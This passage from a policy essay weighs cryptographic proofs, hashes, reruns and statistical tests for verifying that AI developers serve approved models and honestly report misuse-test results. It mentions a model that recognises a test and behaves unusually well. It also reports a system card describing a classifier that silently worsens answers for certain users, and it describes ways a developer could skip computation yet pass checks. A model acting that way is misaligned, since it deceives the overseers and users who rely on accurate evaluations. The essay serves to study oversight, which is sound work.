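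A developer could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to its replies. Proving all of them with FlashProve would multiply its GPU costs by more than 70, but proving a random one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9%. If the developer used a different model for 1% of replies, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of catching the switch. The authority would have to choose which replies to check after the developer had sent them. The developer would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model, or replies from the correct model would sometimes fail the check.

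Song proposes to avoid that last problem by checking random pieces of the calculation as the GPU actually performed it, with some tolerance for rounding. But under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. One independent researcher produced the design, and its main full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

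An assessor that holds a copy of the weights can rerun some of the developer's logged requests and compare the answers, allowing for differences in rounding. A government laboratory might be able to do this, but most customers couldn't.

Outsiders with no special access can look for statistical differences between a service's replies and those of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested this method on services offering two open models. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The method is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but too unreliable to justify withdrawing a licence.

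Even an exact match between the weights may not be enough, because customers use a whole system. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that, according to Fable's system card, a classifier would detect when someone was using the model to develop other frontier models and would silently make the model's answers worse. The weights, and therefore their hash, would be the same for every customer. More hashes, or a commitment to the whole configuration as in Song's design, could also tie the certificate to the classifiers, system prompt and tools.

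Hashes would at least make it easier to enforce an expiry rule. If every reply were tied to a hash, the authority would notice any change to the hashed files without waiting for the developer to disclose it. The authority would still have to ask what had changed and whether it mattered.

### A proof that a model passed a misuse test

Suppose an authority has a bank of 100,000 requests for help with hacking and wants to know how often a model refuses them. The developer commits to the weights before the authority draws 3,000 requests at random, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the sample.

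If each request and reply came to about 1,000 tokens, a system as fast as FlashProve could produce the proofs in about eight hours on one GPU, and they would take up 56 GB. Computing time and storage are therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a fixed test of short answers on a model of this size. Someone still has to decide which replies count as refusals. If another AI model does the grading, the developer has to prove that model's computations too, or let the authority read the replies.

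If the model refuses all 3,000 requests, the authority can be 95% confident that the model would comply with no more than about 0.1% of the requests in the bank. The authority can also be confident that nobody invented the results or ran the test on a safer model, so it doesn't need to send someone to watch.

The authority still has to judge whether the bank resembles what real attackers would try, and whether a failure rate of 0.1% is low enough. A model that recognised the test and behaved unusually well would produce an equally valid proof. The authority also does not learn whether the developer followed its own safety framework, how well it protects the weights, or whether its trusted partners can keep intruders out of their accounts.

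A similar proof could have confirmed Anthropic's success rate for Fable 5's new classifier and shown how many attempts it was based on. Commerce would still have had to decide how dangerous the reported technique was and whether attackers would find another.

Supporters can reply that these methods don't need to settle everything to be useful. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could check that a company serves only approved models without seeing its weights or hardware. Schnabl and colleagues add that developers would bear more of the cost of testing, which would help regulators with small budgets. They also argue that companies might agree to more tests if they could keep their models secret.

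This reply is largely right about fabricated results. A signed record of each test would have made it much harder for Gujarat's pollution auditors to invent readings, but it would have done little about PIP's breast implants, which the certifier never tested. An authority that accepts a proof instead of an assessor's account of the results therefore still needs an expert to examine the test itself.
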